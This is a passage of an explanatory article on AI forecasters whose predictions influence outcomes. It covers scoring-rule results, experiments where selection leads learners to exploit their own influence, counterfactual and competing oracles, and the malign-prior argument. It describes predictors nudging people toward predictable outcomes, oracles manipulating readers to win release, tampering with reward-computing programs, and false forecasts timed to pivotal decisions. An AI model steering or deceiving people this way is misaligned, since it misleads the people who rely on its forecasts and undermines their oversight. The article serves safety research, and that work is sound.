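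Predictions of 10% and 90% again have equal squared error. But a calculation with the same function shows that neither is optimal if the loss accounts for the prediction's effect on the outcome. Predicting a run with certainty gives the lowest expected loss, and a run then happens 94.6% of the time. Panic is slightly more predictable than calm in this example, so a predictor trained this way would favour predicting a run.

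### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues asked how common the problem in the theatre example is. They consider an expert, human or machine, who knows the reaction function and chooses the forecast with the highest expected score. The score is strictly proper, meaning that it rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence, as log loss and squared error do. They prove that for any such score, there are reaction functions with exactly one self-consistent prediction and a different forecast that scores better. In some of these reaction functions, a change in the forecast moves the true probability by a smaller amount, so the problem can occur even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best forecast for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function has zero probability of being self-consistent,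 leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

This is because a small lie is penalized very little. Take f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p, where influence is weak and the self-consistent prediction is 0.875. If the forecaster announces 0.885 instead, the true probability rises to 0.877. The gap between forecast and truth adds about 0.00006 to the expected squared error, while the event's greater predictability reduces it by about 0.0015, more than 20 times as much. Further exaggeration keeps lowering the expected error up to a forecast of 100%, although the event then happens only 90% of the time.

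Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the error can be no larger than the strength of the influence multiplied by a factor that depends on the scoring rule. For squared error and two outcomes, the announced probability can differ from the true one by at most half the slope of the reaction function. A slope of 0.2 therefore allows an error of ten percentage points, as in the previous example. In their simulations with two outcomes, the largest errors reached the bound for slopes up to 0.5. With steeper slopes the errors became smaller, because forecasts cannot go below 0% or above 100% and the true probability follows the forecast more closely.

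They then simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 random linear reaction functions, of which 948 finished within the time limit. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between the five announced and five true probabilities, averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. The average distance to the self-consistent prediction was 0.152. The position of the self-consistent prediction mattered more than the strength of the influence. The results indicate that errors of this size are ordinary when forecasts influence outcomes, but because the reaction functions were random toy examples, they don't show how strongly real forecasts influence real events.

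A better scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously from one probability to another. A human forecaster might receive millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. If there are several self-consistent predictions, the expert would still prefer either the highest or the lowest. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. As an alternative, Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training that holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast.

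### The Predict-O-Matic

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored many of these questions in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019), about a machine meant only to predict as accurately as possible. An intern worries that there may be several self-fulfilling answers and that the machine will have to choose between them. A mathematician points out that the machine's learning algorithm only moves its outputs towards what happened, whereas reinforcement learning looks for outputs that bring reward. The machine's algorithm need not find a self-fulfilling prophecy and could keep cycling between predictions. The forecaster Nuño Sempere also lists a nudge towards predictability among the story's problems in his post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* (2020), which looks for actual cases.

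The story adds competition. An economist in it compares the learning algorithm to a prediction market, where traders profit by improving on the market's forecast. A trader who can influence events gains most by causing something the others did not expect. If a predictor contains many smaller strategies that compete for weight in this way, the competition might favor those that make the world more surprising, which is the opposite of roystgnr's worry. Demski described this as speculative. He said he did not confidently stand behind any character's view, and that the ending was partly meant to show that none of them had got it right.

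### An experiment with selection

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests when learning algorithms begin to exploit their own influence. It distinguishes between an incentive that is present, because some behaviour would improve the score, and one that is revealed, because the algorithm would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a learner might score better by driving away users who are hard to predict, but never discover this because its training does not connect its current outputs with its future users.

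They built small environments that offered an honest way to do well and a way that relied on influence. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers at each step and is scored by squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best immediate guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step. A high guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now but makes the next step easier.

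The other environment is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step but reduces the reward at the next step by a full point. The algorithm's objective includes only the immediate reward, so the researchers wanted it to defect every time. If it cooperated, it was giving up immediate reward for later reward that was outside its objective.

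Ordinary training passed both tests, almost never revealing the hidden incentive. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had the same short-sighted objective, but when populations were large and selection was frequent, learners often made the high guess or cooperated. This happened because learners that had made their own environment easier scored better, and the outer loop copied them.

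Selection over a longer period only partly explained the failures, which also occurred when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picked up a correlation between cooperation and high scores, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and is enjoying the benefit. To check this, they tried Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner came to cooperate most of the time, but this happened only with specially chosen starting conditions. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

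They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted which article a user would click. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The environment therefore changed even under ordinary training, and they tested whether selection would make it change more. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, selecting for accuracy every ten steps made predictions improve sooner. Users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated. The extra drift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate learners caused less drift with selection than without it.

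The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's efforts benefit the next. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and selection at every step. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning failures, but it did not significantly change the drift under selection in the recommender simulation.

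The learner in the guessing test had only two numbers to adjust, and the recommender had a single hidden layer of 100 units. Results from such small systems cannot show how often a large model would learn to exploit its influence. But the outer loop changed what the learners did while the loss stayed the same, so knowing the loss function isn't enough to rule out such exploitation. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related practical problem of detecting when changes in a stream of data come from a model's own predictions, but it does not test whether learners come to exploit those changes.

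### Where the pressure to steer comes from

Offline training does not reward a predictor for influencing outcomes, because no forecast can lower its loss by changing the training data. Published forecasts may still change the world and may be wrong as a result.

Each round of retraining moves the model towards the results of the last forecast and treats those results as fixed. Over repeated rounds, the forecast and the world can drift a long way together, as they did in the theatre example, and the starting point may determine where they end up. But this process does not reward a forecast for making events more predictable, and the theatre's expected loss rose throughout.

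Training creates pressure to steer outcomes when it compares forecasts by the results each one helped to cause. An objective that counts a forecast's influence on the outcome does this directly. An outer loop, which can consist of people choosing between models, can do it without any change to the objective. Suppose a company runs several versions of a recommender, each with its own group of users, and every month keeps the version that best predicted its users' clicks. Even if every version trains only on past data, the company will favour those whose users have become easier to predict. Comparing the versions on records that none of them had influenced would avoid this.

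roystgnr's two arguments therefore apply to different machines. The one about a more predictable world needs training, or a search for answers, that counts influence, whereas self-consistent predictions can result from retraining alone, with no preference for any of them. A model with frozen parameters that reads news about its own earlier forecasts is a further case. It may infer from its input that its forecasts change events and allow for this in the next one, and what it does then depends on what its earlier training taught it.

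## Ways to stop a predictor from exploiting its influence

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A forecast that nobody reads cannot influence the event it is about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design an oracle with no reason to manipulate its readers. They assume that the oracle would choose to escape if it could and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to let it out. After each answer, a random draw decides whether anyone will read it. Usually people do, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down. Occasionally there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system then waits for the event, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

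The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the quantity to predict, S is a scoring rule that rewards honesty, and I is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore does best by announcing the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer, and this value does not depend on what the answer is. An answer that persuaded the operators to release the oracle would earn no reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which no path leads from the actual state of the world to the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the machine uses for planning.

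Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 fictional companies whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody sees a forecast. If the public sees one, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned anyway plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A small neural network that learned only from erasures, when nobody reads the forecast, reduced its error on unread forecasts to zero but continued to make errors on published ones. For this company, it learns to predict 6, while the self-consistent prediction, which would be correct if published, is 10.5.

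Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers this a basic flaw. The answer assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who has read it knows that assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong situation. But people sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once announced. For example, engineers need to know that a dam will burst if nobody warns them. The design is much less useful to a founder who wants to know how their company will do after investors have seen the forecast.

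A world in which nobody reads the forecast can also be unusual. If officials expect a forecast every morning and one day none arrives, they may delay decisions or look for advice elsewhere, and the forecast has to describe a world in which they do so. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says operators are likely to reword the question and ask it again. The oracle would then be learning from a world that its answers on the subject had still influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

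Several organisations with separate oracles would face this problem even if none of them repeated a question. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company that would have made 6, and the public reacts to either forecast as in the experiment. When the first oracle's answer goes unread, people still see the second's. If the second predicts 6, the first learns to predict 7.8. The second then learns to predict 8.88, and their predictions keep rising towards 10.5, the self-consistent prediction that the design was meant to avoid. A commenter on a related forum post suggested that the oracles' owners could prevent this by coordinating their random draws, so that all the answers go unread at the same time.

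*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also considers asking about a world in which the oracle does not exist. People in that world would have a reason to build one, so the question would have to rule out all oracles, and the answer might then be little help in making decisions in a world that has them. Nobody knows how to train for such a question either, because no training episode can take place in that world. As a compromise, the post suggests imagining that a simpler oracle with fixed answers replaces the real one. In the theatre example, if the replacement always announced a 30% chance of a sell-out, the real oracle would answer 34%. That answer would still be slightly wrong once published, but the question has only one answer, so the oracle cannot choose among self-consistent predictions.

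### Unread answers in machine learning

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) translates the design into ordinary machine learning. The predictor answers every question, and a random draw then selects a few answers for training. Nobody sees those answers until the outcome is known, and a simple program measures how far each one was from the outcome. The random selection comes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any question may be selected, and the predictor cannot tell which will be, so the training questions are a fair sample of the questions people ask. The predictor can also keep learning as the world changes. But learning is slow. If the draw selects 1% of questions, 1,000 training examples require 100,000 questions.

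Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the program computing the error is a physical system in the same world as the oracle. Protecting that program from tampering means trying to contain a machine that may be looking for ways around the barriers. Wei Dai first replied that the risk seemed much smaller if the answer stayed in a memory buffer until it went through a simple comparison with an independently produced label. He later conceded part of the point, because in every episode without tampering, a model that tries to match its answer to the label behaves the same as one that would alter the label if it could, so training cannot distinguish them. Designers need a model that minimises its error while ignoring any influence it has on the label, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

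Another commenter, Ofer, showed that the learning rule matters too. He imagined a rule that scrambles all of a model's parameters whenever the model fails an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. The rule depends only on the current episode, but the models that go unscrambled for a long time are those that keep succeeding, including any that arrange their own future success. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters a little at a time to reduce the current error, doesn't obviously favor such models. Wei Dai argued that gradient descent would push a model away from accepting a larger error now for a smaller one later.

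Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts an oracle to a short list of answers that people have vetted, such as yes and no. This limits how much an answer can manipulate its reader, but it does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the oracle names the share that will rise most, investors may buy that share because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions where announcing the answer does not change which answer is best.

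### Predictors with no concept of themselves

A designer might instead try to hide the predictor's own role from it. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steve Byrnes proposed a system that models the world without any concept of "me". It might learn from the news that an AI project is using a supercomputer in Mexico, without connecting that project with itself. To find a cure for cancer, its operators would have it search its model for the least improbable story in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. He argued that such a system could not plan to manipulate its readers, because it would not represent its outputs as affecting them.

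Byrnes called the post preliminary brainstorming, and after publication he corrected two of his examples of self-unawareness. He withdrew the first, which was any fixed calculation on a given input. The second was Solomonoff induction, and he noted that the predictive program it selects might itself contain a concept of "me". A commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe from problems of agency, but said that nobody knows how to build one. A system that affects the world can often predict it better if it knows about its own effects, so training for accuracy may favour self-knowledge.

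John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, thought a predictor would normally lack self-awareness. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it does in any other data, and he expected that it would need special code to treat one object in the world as "me". He compared this with a stock analyst who is about to publish a column saying that a share is overvalued. The analyst realises that the column would make the price fall, and looks for a column that would still be correct after publication. Checking how publication would affect a prediction's accuracy is an extra step that plain prediction does not include.

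Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that if the training data forces a model to represent the predictor, the model contains two descriptions of the same process, one that it uses to make predictions and one in its picture of the world. Training tends to favour simple models, and a model that uses one description for both purposes is simpler. Maxwell replied that a compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that training produces nearly all of a modern language model's predictive machinery, so the duplicated information is in the part that training simplifies.

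Lukas Finnveden agreed that a predictor trained on a fixed set of past cases would probably lack the kind of self-model that worried him. But if its developers let it make real forecasts and then scored them on what happened, he expected training to favour models that recognised their own influence and found self-consistent predictions. Maxwell replied that this was reinforcement learning, which he had not meant to defend. Finnveden worried that developers might do this while believing they were only training a predictor.

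Even so, a predictor can make self-fulfilling forecasts without any self-awareness. A commenter called Bunthut won a prize Maxwell had offered for an example. In it, a predictor has the crude belief that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paper clips, but it does not know that it is the box. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The answer depends on how carefully the person protects the records, which depends on what the box says. A gloomy forecast would make the person switch to paper, which needs paper clips, so the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. It announces that number, which is correct, and by doing so makes its belief about the box true.

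Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gave an example in which the predictor doesn't even have a belief about the box. It predicts outcome A or B at random, in proportion to how often it thinks each occurs. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time; if it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its forecasts have no effect and only learns how often each outcome occurs. Because B sometimes follows a prediction of A, but A never follows a prediction of B, it eventually learns to predict B every time. If developers retrained it on large batches of results, the share of A would fall by 1% per round and halve after about 69 rounds.

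In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell added the case of a predictor that believes another machine is always right. If the predictor revises its forecast until it is consistent, it will look for a future in which the other machine's forecast comes true after people hear it. Making a predictor unaware of itself therefore stops it from recognising its outputs as its own and planning with them, but it could still steer events through its data or its beliefs about other predictors. Maxwell suggested asking the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored all predictors, and then what would happen if people took a particular action.

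### Making predictors compete

Asking a predictor what would follow from a particular action can remove only part of its influence. If a forecast affects events only by changing what people do, it can't change what follows from a fixed action. But people then use the forecasts to choose an action, and the predictor can influence that choice.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates the difficulty with an example from earlier work. Suppose plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25% of the time. A manager asks a predictor about both, picks the plan with the better forecast, and scores the forecast for that plan by log loss. If the predictor is honest, the manager picks plan A, and the expected loss is 1 bit. If it claims that plan A has only a 20% chance, the manager picks plan B, where an honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.81 bits. Lying about the better plan lowers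 the predictor's expected loss because the worse plan is more predictable. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single predictor avoids this if the manager always takes the plan that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike.

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and score each against the others. With n predictors, the score of predictor i after action a is

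Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other n − 1 predictors,

where pᵢ is its forecast for that action, q is the true distribution of outcomes, and s is an ordinary scoring rule that rewards honesty. The scores always add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, every predictor's accuracy can improve, but nobody gains on the others.

His main theorem combines this score with an "optimistic" manager, who believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. An equilibrium is a situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the manager takes the truly best action, all the predictors are honest about that action, and none can gain by lying about the others.

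With the two plans, for example, both predictors score zero if both are honest. If one of them claims that plan A has a 20% chance, the manager believes the other's 50% and still picks plan A. The liar's expected loss is 1.32 bits and the honest predictor's is 1 bit, so the liar scores −0.32. If both tell the same lie, the manager picks plan B and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.32 by telling the truth. A predictor also loses by exaggerating. If it gives plan B a 60% chance, the manager picks plan B, and the predictor scores about −0.36 against its honest rival.

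Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that gives this guarantee and treats outcomes, actions and predictors alike must be zero-sum. He concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident and that developers must deliberately build in the competition.

He tested the rule in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with better forecasts. The training deliberately let the predictor learn from its effect on the decision. Without competition, the predictor became the most accurate about the action the decision maker took, because it steered the decision towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. When the predictor competed with a copy or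 a slightly different version of itself, both accuracy and results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer the decision. He retrained some in competition and others with their influence on the decision removed from the calculation, a method he compares to training on historical data. Competing with an identical copy worked about as well as removing the influence, so it adds little where developers can remove the influence directly. Competing with a slightly different version removed the steering faster and more completely, possibly because the decision maker then tried more kinds of action.

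The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves the case of unequal information for later work. It also assumes that their only aim is to score well. Two predictors that shared another aim could give the same deliberately false forecast and each still score zero. The result also depends on how the actions are described. If someone asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but not which dish, a forecast can still influence the order. For instance, a prediction that the diner will not enjoy the meal could lead them to choose a cheap dish.

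### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer. He wants to stop the oracle from choosing between several self-consistent predictions, meaning predictions that would be accurate if announced. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will also read the answer. A probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be accurate if announced, although 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different announcement would move the actual probability towards 0.1 or 0.9. The oracle's choice therefore affects the company's future, but the question gives it no basis for choosing among the three.

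Heitzig therefore has the oracle announce a set of probabilities. It isn't enough to require that the probability resulting from the announcement lie somewhere in the set. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test and have no element in common, so there is no smallest acceptable set, and the oracle would still have to choose. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 passes too, and says nothing. Heitzig's stronger condition is

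C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C },

where f(C′) is the probability of success if the oracle announces C′. A reader who hears C may narrow it down to some part C′ and act on that. The condition requires every such reading to lead to a probability inside C, and every probability in C to result from some reading.

Enlarging C can only add values to the right-hand side, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution. The oracle can build this solution starting from the empty set. In a numerical version of the example, the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle refuses to answer, so 0.40 is the first value in the set. Announcing 0.40 would lower the chance to about 0.31, so 0.31 is added too. The calculation continues until no new values appear, with a further step to include any limits the values approach.

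The result contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because a process that starts at 0.40 never passes 0.8, the dividing line between failure and success. If the oracle must report an unbroken interval, the same reaction function gives 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig also offers a version that must include every self-consistent prediction, which gives 0.10 to 0.90. The founder wanted a probability, but she learns only that her company is probably not certain to fail or certain to succeed. If announcements don't affect the outcome, all the versions give the ordinary forecast.

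The designers, rather than the oracle, now choose the rule for announcing a range, and their choice affects the outcome. In the numerical example, the founder reacts to the middle of the announced range, and a wide range pulls her chances back towards 40%. By Heitzig's formula, announcing 0.10 to 0.40 gives the startup a 22% chance of success, while announcing 0.10 to 0.90 gives it 41%. Heitzig does not settle which version is better. He argues that a fixed rule leaves the system no choice it could use to steer towards outcomes it favours, and that people can inspect the rule in advance.

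Learning f is also difficult. To find the smallest set, the oracle has to estimate how people would react to many announcements it will never make, but it can observe the outcome only of the one it does make. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Errors in those estimates could change the answer substantially if they put the starting point on the wrong side of a threshold such as 0.8.

### Training forecasters on questions that have already resolved

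Developers who train language models to forecast can avoid much of this problem by using questions whose answers are already known, such as whether a bill passed by a certain date. They restrict the model to information from before the outcome. The model reasons about each question and states a probability, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to good scores more likely.

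Training on questions whose outcomes are already known mostly removes the 2011 worry that a reinforcement learning system might manipulate people into rewarding it, because only the scoring program is left to manipulate. If a bill passed, an 80% forecast that it would pass has a squared error of 0.04, whatever effect the forecast might have had on the legislators. The model tries many answers and keeps what works, but every answer is scored against the same fixed outcome, so the training is offline for this purpose. If the past contains other people's self-fulfilling forecasts, the model can learn from them that announcements affect events, but it earns no reward for affecting events itself.

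How the model will use that knowledge after release is less certain. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that past data contains no case in which the model's own answer changed the outcome, so a model that accounts for its influence can get the same training score as one that ignores it. Hudson lists this as one way steering could arise without anyone training for it. The model learns to be accurate on past data and is then used in a situation where it can make its forecasts come true.

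A widely read forecaster's incentives change if it keeps learning from the questions it answers in public. Suppose a website applies the same reinforcement learning to its nightly forecasts for the theatre. Training on the old records favours a forecast of 0.3. Once published, that forecast has an expected squared error of 0.226, while a forecast of 0.2 has an error of 0.196, because the lower forecast keeps people away and makes the result more predictable. The learning algorithm doesn't need a model of why 0.2 scores better. It only has to vary the published forecast slightly from night to night and favour the values that score well. This pushes a forecast that starts at 0.3 towards 0, and would push one that starts above 0.5 towards 1.

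The developers could instead publish one forecast each night, generate several others privately and score them all against that night's result. The private forecasts do not influence that result, so the training behaves like repeated retraining, which moves towards 0.5. Users of the website would never see this difference in the training code.

A forecaster's owners could also keep a random sample of its forecasts private until the events are over and train only on those, as Wei Dai proposed. This leaves them with less training data, and it works only if other published forecasts do not influence the events in place of the private ones. If a popular forecaster withheld its probability for an election, for example, voters would still read other forecasts, which could affect the result it trained on.

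## Whether an ideal predictor can be captured by its own hypotheses

Scoring a forecaster only on outcomes it could not affect removes its reward for steering them. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that a predictor could give dangerous forecasts even if it had never had such a reward. His example was Solomonoff induction, which has no goal of its own and predicts by taking a weighted sum of many programs' predictions. The danger comes from the programs, some of which may contain intelligent beings who care what the predictor's users do. A *malign hypothesis* is an explanation of the data that contains such an agent, who predicts well in order to gain influence later. If a malign hypothesis dominated the sum, the forecasts would depend on their own effects.

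In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu sets out Christiano's argument in detail. The "prior" is the set of weights that the method gives to programs before it receives any data. Researchers still disagree about the argument. In the title of one post, for example, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but says "It's not a big deal." His post is one of ten about the argument, dated 2018 to 2025, that are listed on *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index page last edited in February 2026.

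### From short programs to false forecasts

The argument begins with the claim that some short programs describe universes containing intelligent life. Such a program needs to specify only the laws and starting conditions from which that life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He estimates that the rules take about 4 bytes in a favourable programming language, a starting pattern 8 bytes, and an instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals 2 bytes. He puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, since nobody knows which patterns would lead to intelligent life.

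Next, some of the inhabitants might want to influence people who use the prior, and they could do so because the program's output depends on what happens in their universe. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if not. People could control this output by moving iron. The user's calculation includes whatever the inhabitants do, so its result depends on their choices even though no signal passes between the universes. They might use this influence to persuade the user to run a program that serves their values.

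To gain that influence, the inhabitants would first have to print the user's data correctly for a long time. They could then print something false when an important decision depended on the next prediction. One objection is that a program that predicts well and then switches must be longer than one that keeps predicting well. Xu replies that the program only has to describe the inhabitants' universe, and contains no code for the switch because the inhabitants decide when to make it.

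The last claim is that such a program might be shorter than a plain description of the data. Suppose the plain description takes 1,000 bits and the malign one takes 980. The malign hypothesis then gets about a million (2^20) times as much weight. If both have fitted the data so far, the predictor's forecast almost exactly matches the malign hypothesis's. For example, if the plain description gives a piece of software a 1% chance of being safe to run and the malign one gives it 99%, the predictor's forecast is almost exactly 99%.

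### Why a limit on total error does not help

The limit on Solomonoff induction's total error seems to rule this out. When a 1,000-bit program gives the true probability of every bit, the limit of 1,000 bits applies to the predictor's expected log loss in excess of that program's. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, that is 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. In those units, a forecast that differs from the true probability by d adds at least 2d² to the expected loss. The squared differences therefore add up to at most half of 693, or about 347. In general,

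expected sum of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × length of the true program in bits.

For the 1,000-bit program, the average squared error over a billion bits can be at most about 0.00000035.

But the guarantee limits only the sum of the errors, not which forecasts they affect. A forecast of 99% for an event with a true probability of 1% adds about 0.96 to the sum, so the limit allows around 360 such errors. If people base irreversible decisions on only a few dozen forecasts, all of those forecasts could be wrong.

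A malign hypothesis loses weight when it makes a false prediction. If it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to what happens, its weight falls by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. With a lead of 20 bits, it can make about two such errors before the plain description catches up. The first error may be enough to do harm if it leads the operators to run software that they cannot stop. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) adds that some false predictions don't reduce a hypothesis's weight, because they concern options that nobody then chooses.

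Wyeth thinks the danger should fade with time. The inhabitants would intervene only at pivotal moments, and the program has to specify which one. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so pivotal moments must eventually become rare. Each one that passes without a false prediction is also evidence against the malign hypothesis. He admits this could take many years, during which the most important forecasts would be the most vulnerable to manipulation.

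### Counting the bits

The plain description might be the longer one because it has to say where the data comes from. A program that simulates our universe must also pick out one sensor on one planet. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, compares this with another universe that has the same laws of physics and contains a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our planet. The two descriptions are:

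- the laws, plus our universe's starting conditions, plus a pointer to our planet
- the laws, plus the other universe's starting conditions, plus a pointer to one of the simulations

The laws add the same length to both programs. The civilisation and its computers add no length, because they develop from the starting conditions. The programs may therefore be about equally long, and if there are far more simulations than real planets, the simulations together could have most of the weight.

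Wyeth used to reject this because the other civilisation must also specify our planet to simulate it. He partly changed his mind after realising that Solomonoff induction does not assume that its data comes from an observer, or that it is running on a computer. The formula allows the data to come from anywhere, even the inside of a star. The plain description therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data comes from a sensor on a machine that someone uses to make decisions. The manipulators care only about decision-makers, so their description already includes most of this information without extra bits.

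The inhabitants can gain further by concentrating on important users. Xu notes that a program's length depends on the universal computer that defines the prior, so the inhabitants would look for users whose choice of computer makes the inhabitants' own universe short to describe. He guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable computer, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring the rest would gain the inhabitants 20 to 30 bits from the first restriction and 10 from the second.

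An invented example shows how close the two hypotheses could be in length. Suppose the plain description takes 300 bits to specify our universe and 200 to pick out the sensor, for a total of 500. A rival universe takes 130 bits, and its inhabitants choose at random which of 2^350 important streams of data to imitate. Specifying the choice that matches our data takes another 350 bits, so the malign hypothesis totals 480 bits, 20 fewer than the plain description. If the inhabitants can only narrow the choice to 2^390 streams, the total is 520, which is 20 bits more than the plain description. If only one such civilisation in 1,000 would attempt the scheme, the malign total rises by about 10 bits.

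Nobody can calculate the real figures. Xu's range for a universe with intelligent life spans almost 8,000 bits, while he expects the inhabitants to gain 30 to 40 bits by concentrating their efforts. Only the difference in length between the hypotheses matters, because every hypothesis has to account for the same data. So even 1,000 bytes can't be dismissed as small, although Xu points out that the data behind an important decision might contain a million bytes of information. Without the real figures, the argument shows only that a malign hypothesis could win. Similarly, Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

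### What the inhabitants would have to know

The inhabitants would also face practical obstacles. The simplest way to read a universe's output might be to read a certain cell from the first moment onwards, and much of that output would exist before any life did. Xu answers that starting much later adds little to a program's length, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. A plain description would also have to start reading at a particular late time. However, the inhabitants cannot tell from inside their universe which cell a program reads. They would have to guess, or send the same message through many channels, and a program that reads the right one may need extra bits.

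Different civilisations might also push the forecast in different directions, and if their efforts cancelled out, none would have a reason to try. Xu replies that a hypothesis's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. Even 100 equally influential civilisations could coordinate by each acting with a probability of 1%, if all of them valued a small chance of a large gain. Wyeth is less sure they could do this, because none could compute the prior and each would find it hard to reason about the others.

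The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024). No computer program can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so no civilisation inside a program can simulate a person who uses it. The inhabitants could only simulate people who use a computable approximation. If the approximation considers the inhabitants' own program, their simulation of the user must contain a simulation of themselves. The inner copy runs far more slowly than the original, because the computer also has to simulate everything else in both universes. The inhabitants would therefore have produced their output before their simulation reached the prediction they wanted to influence.

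nostalgebraist adds that people with real computers would choose an approximation that favours fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe before printing anything is very slow and would get little weight. The inhabitants could therefore influence the ideal prior but not understand it well enough to use that influence, and could understand practical methods but not influence them.

The first reply to the post argues that the inhabitants don't need an exact simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of reliability the officials look for and exploit them without simulating the government. nostalgebraist answers that a good approximation is not always a safe substitute. In fluid dynamics, ignoring a tiny amount of friction gives the wrong answer for the flow around a wing, because the friction creates a thin layer of air that affects the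 whole flow. Predictors that contain models of predictors might be similarly sensitive to small errors. The inhabitants' task is thus much harder than Xu's account suggests, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

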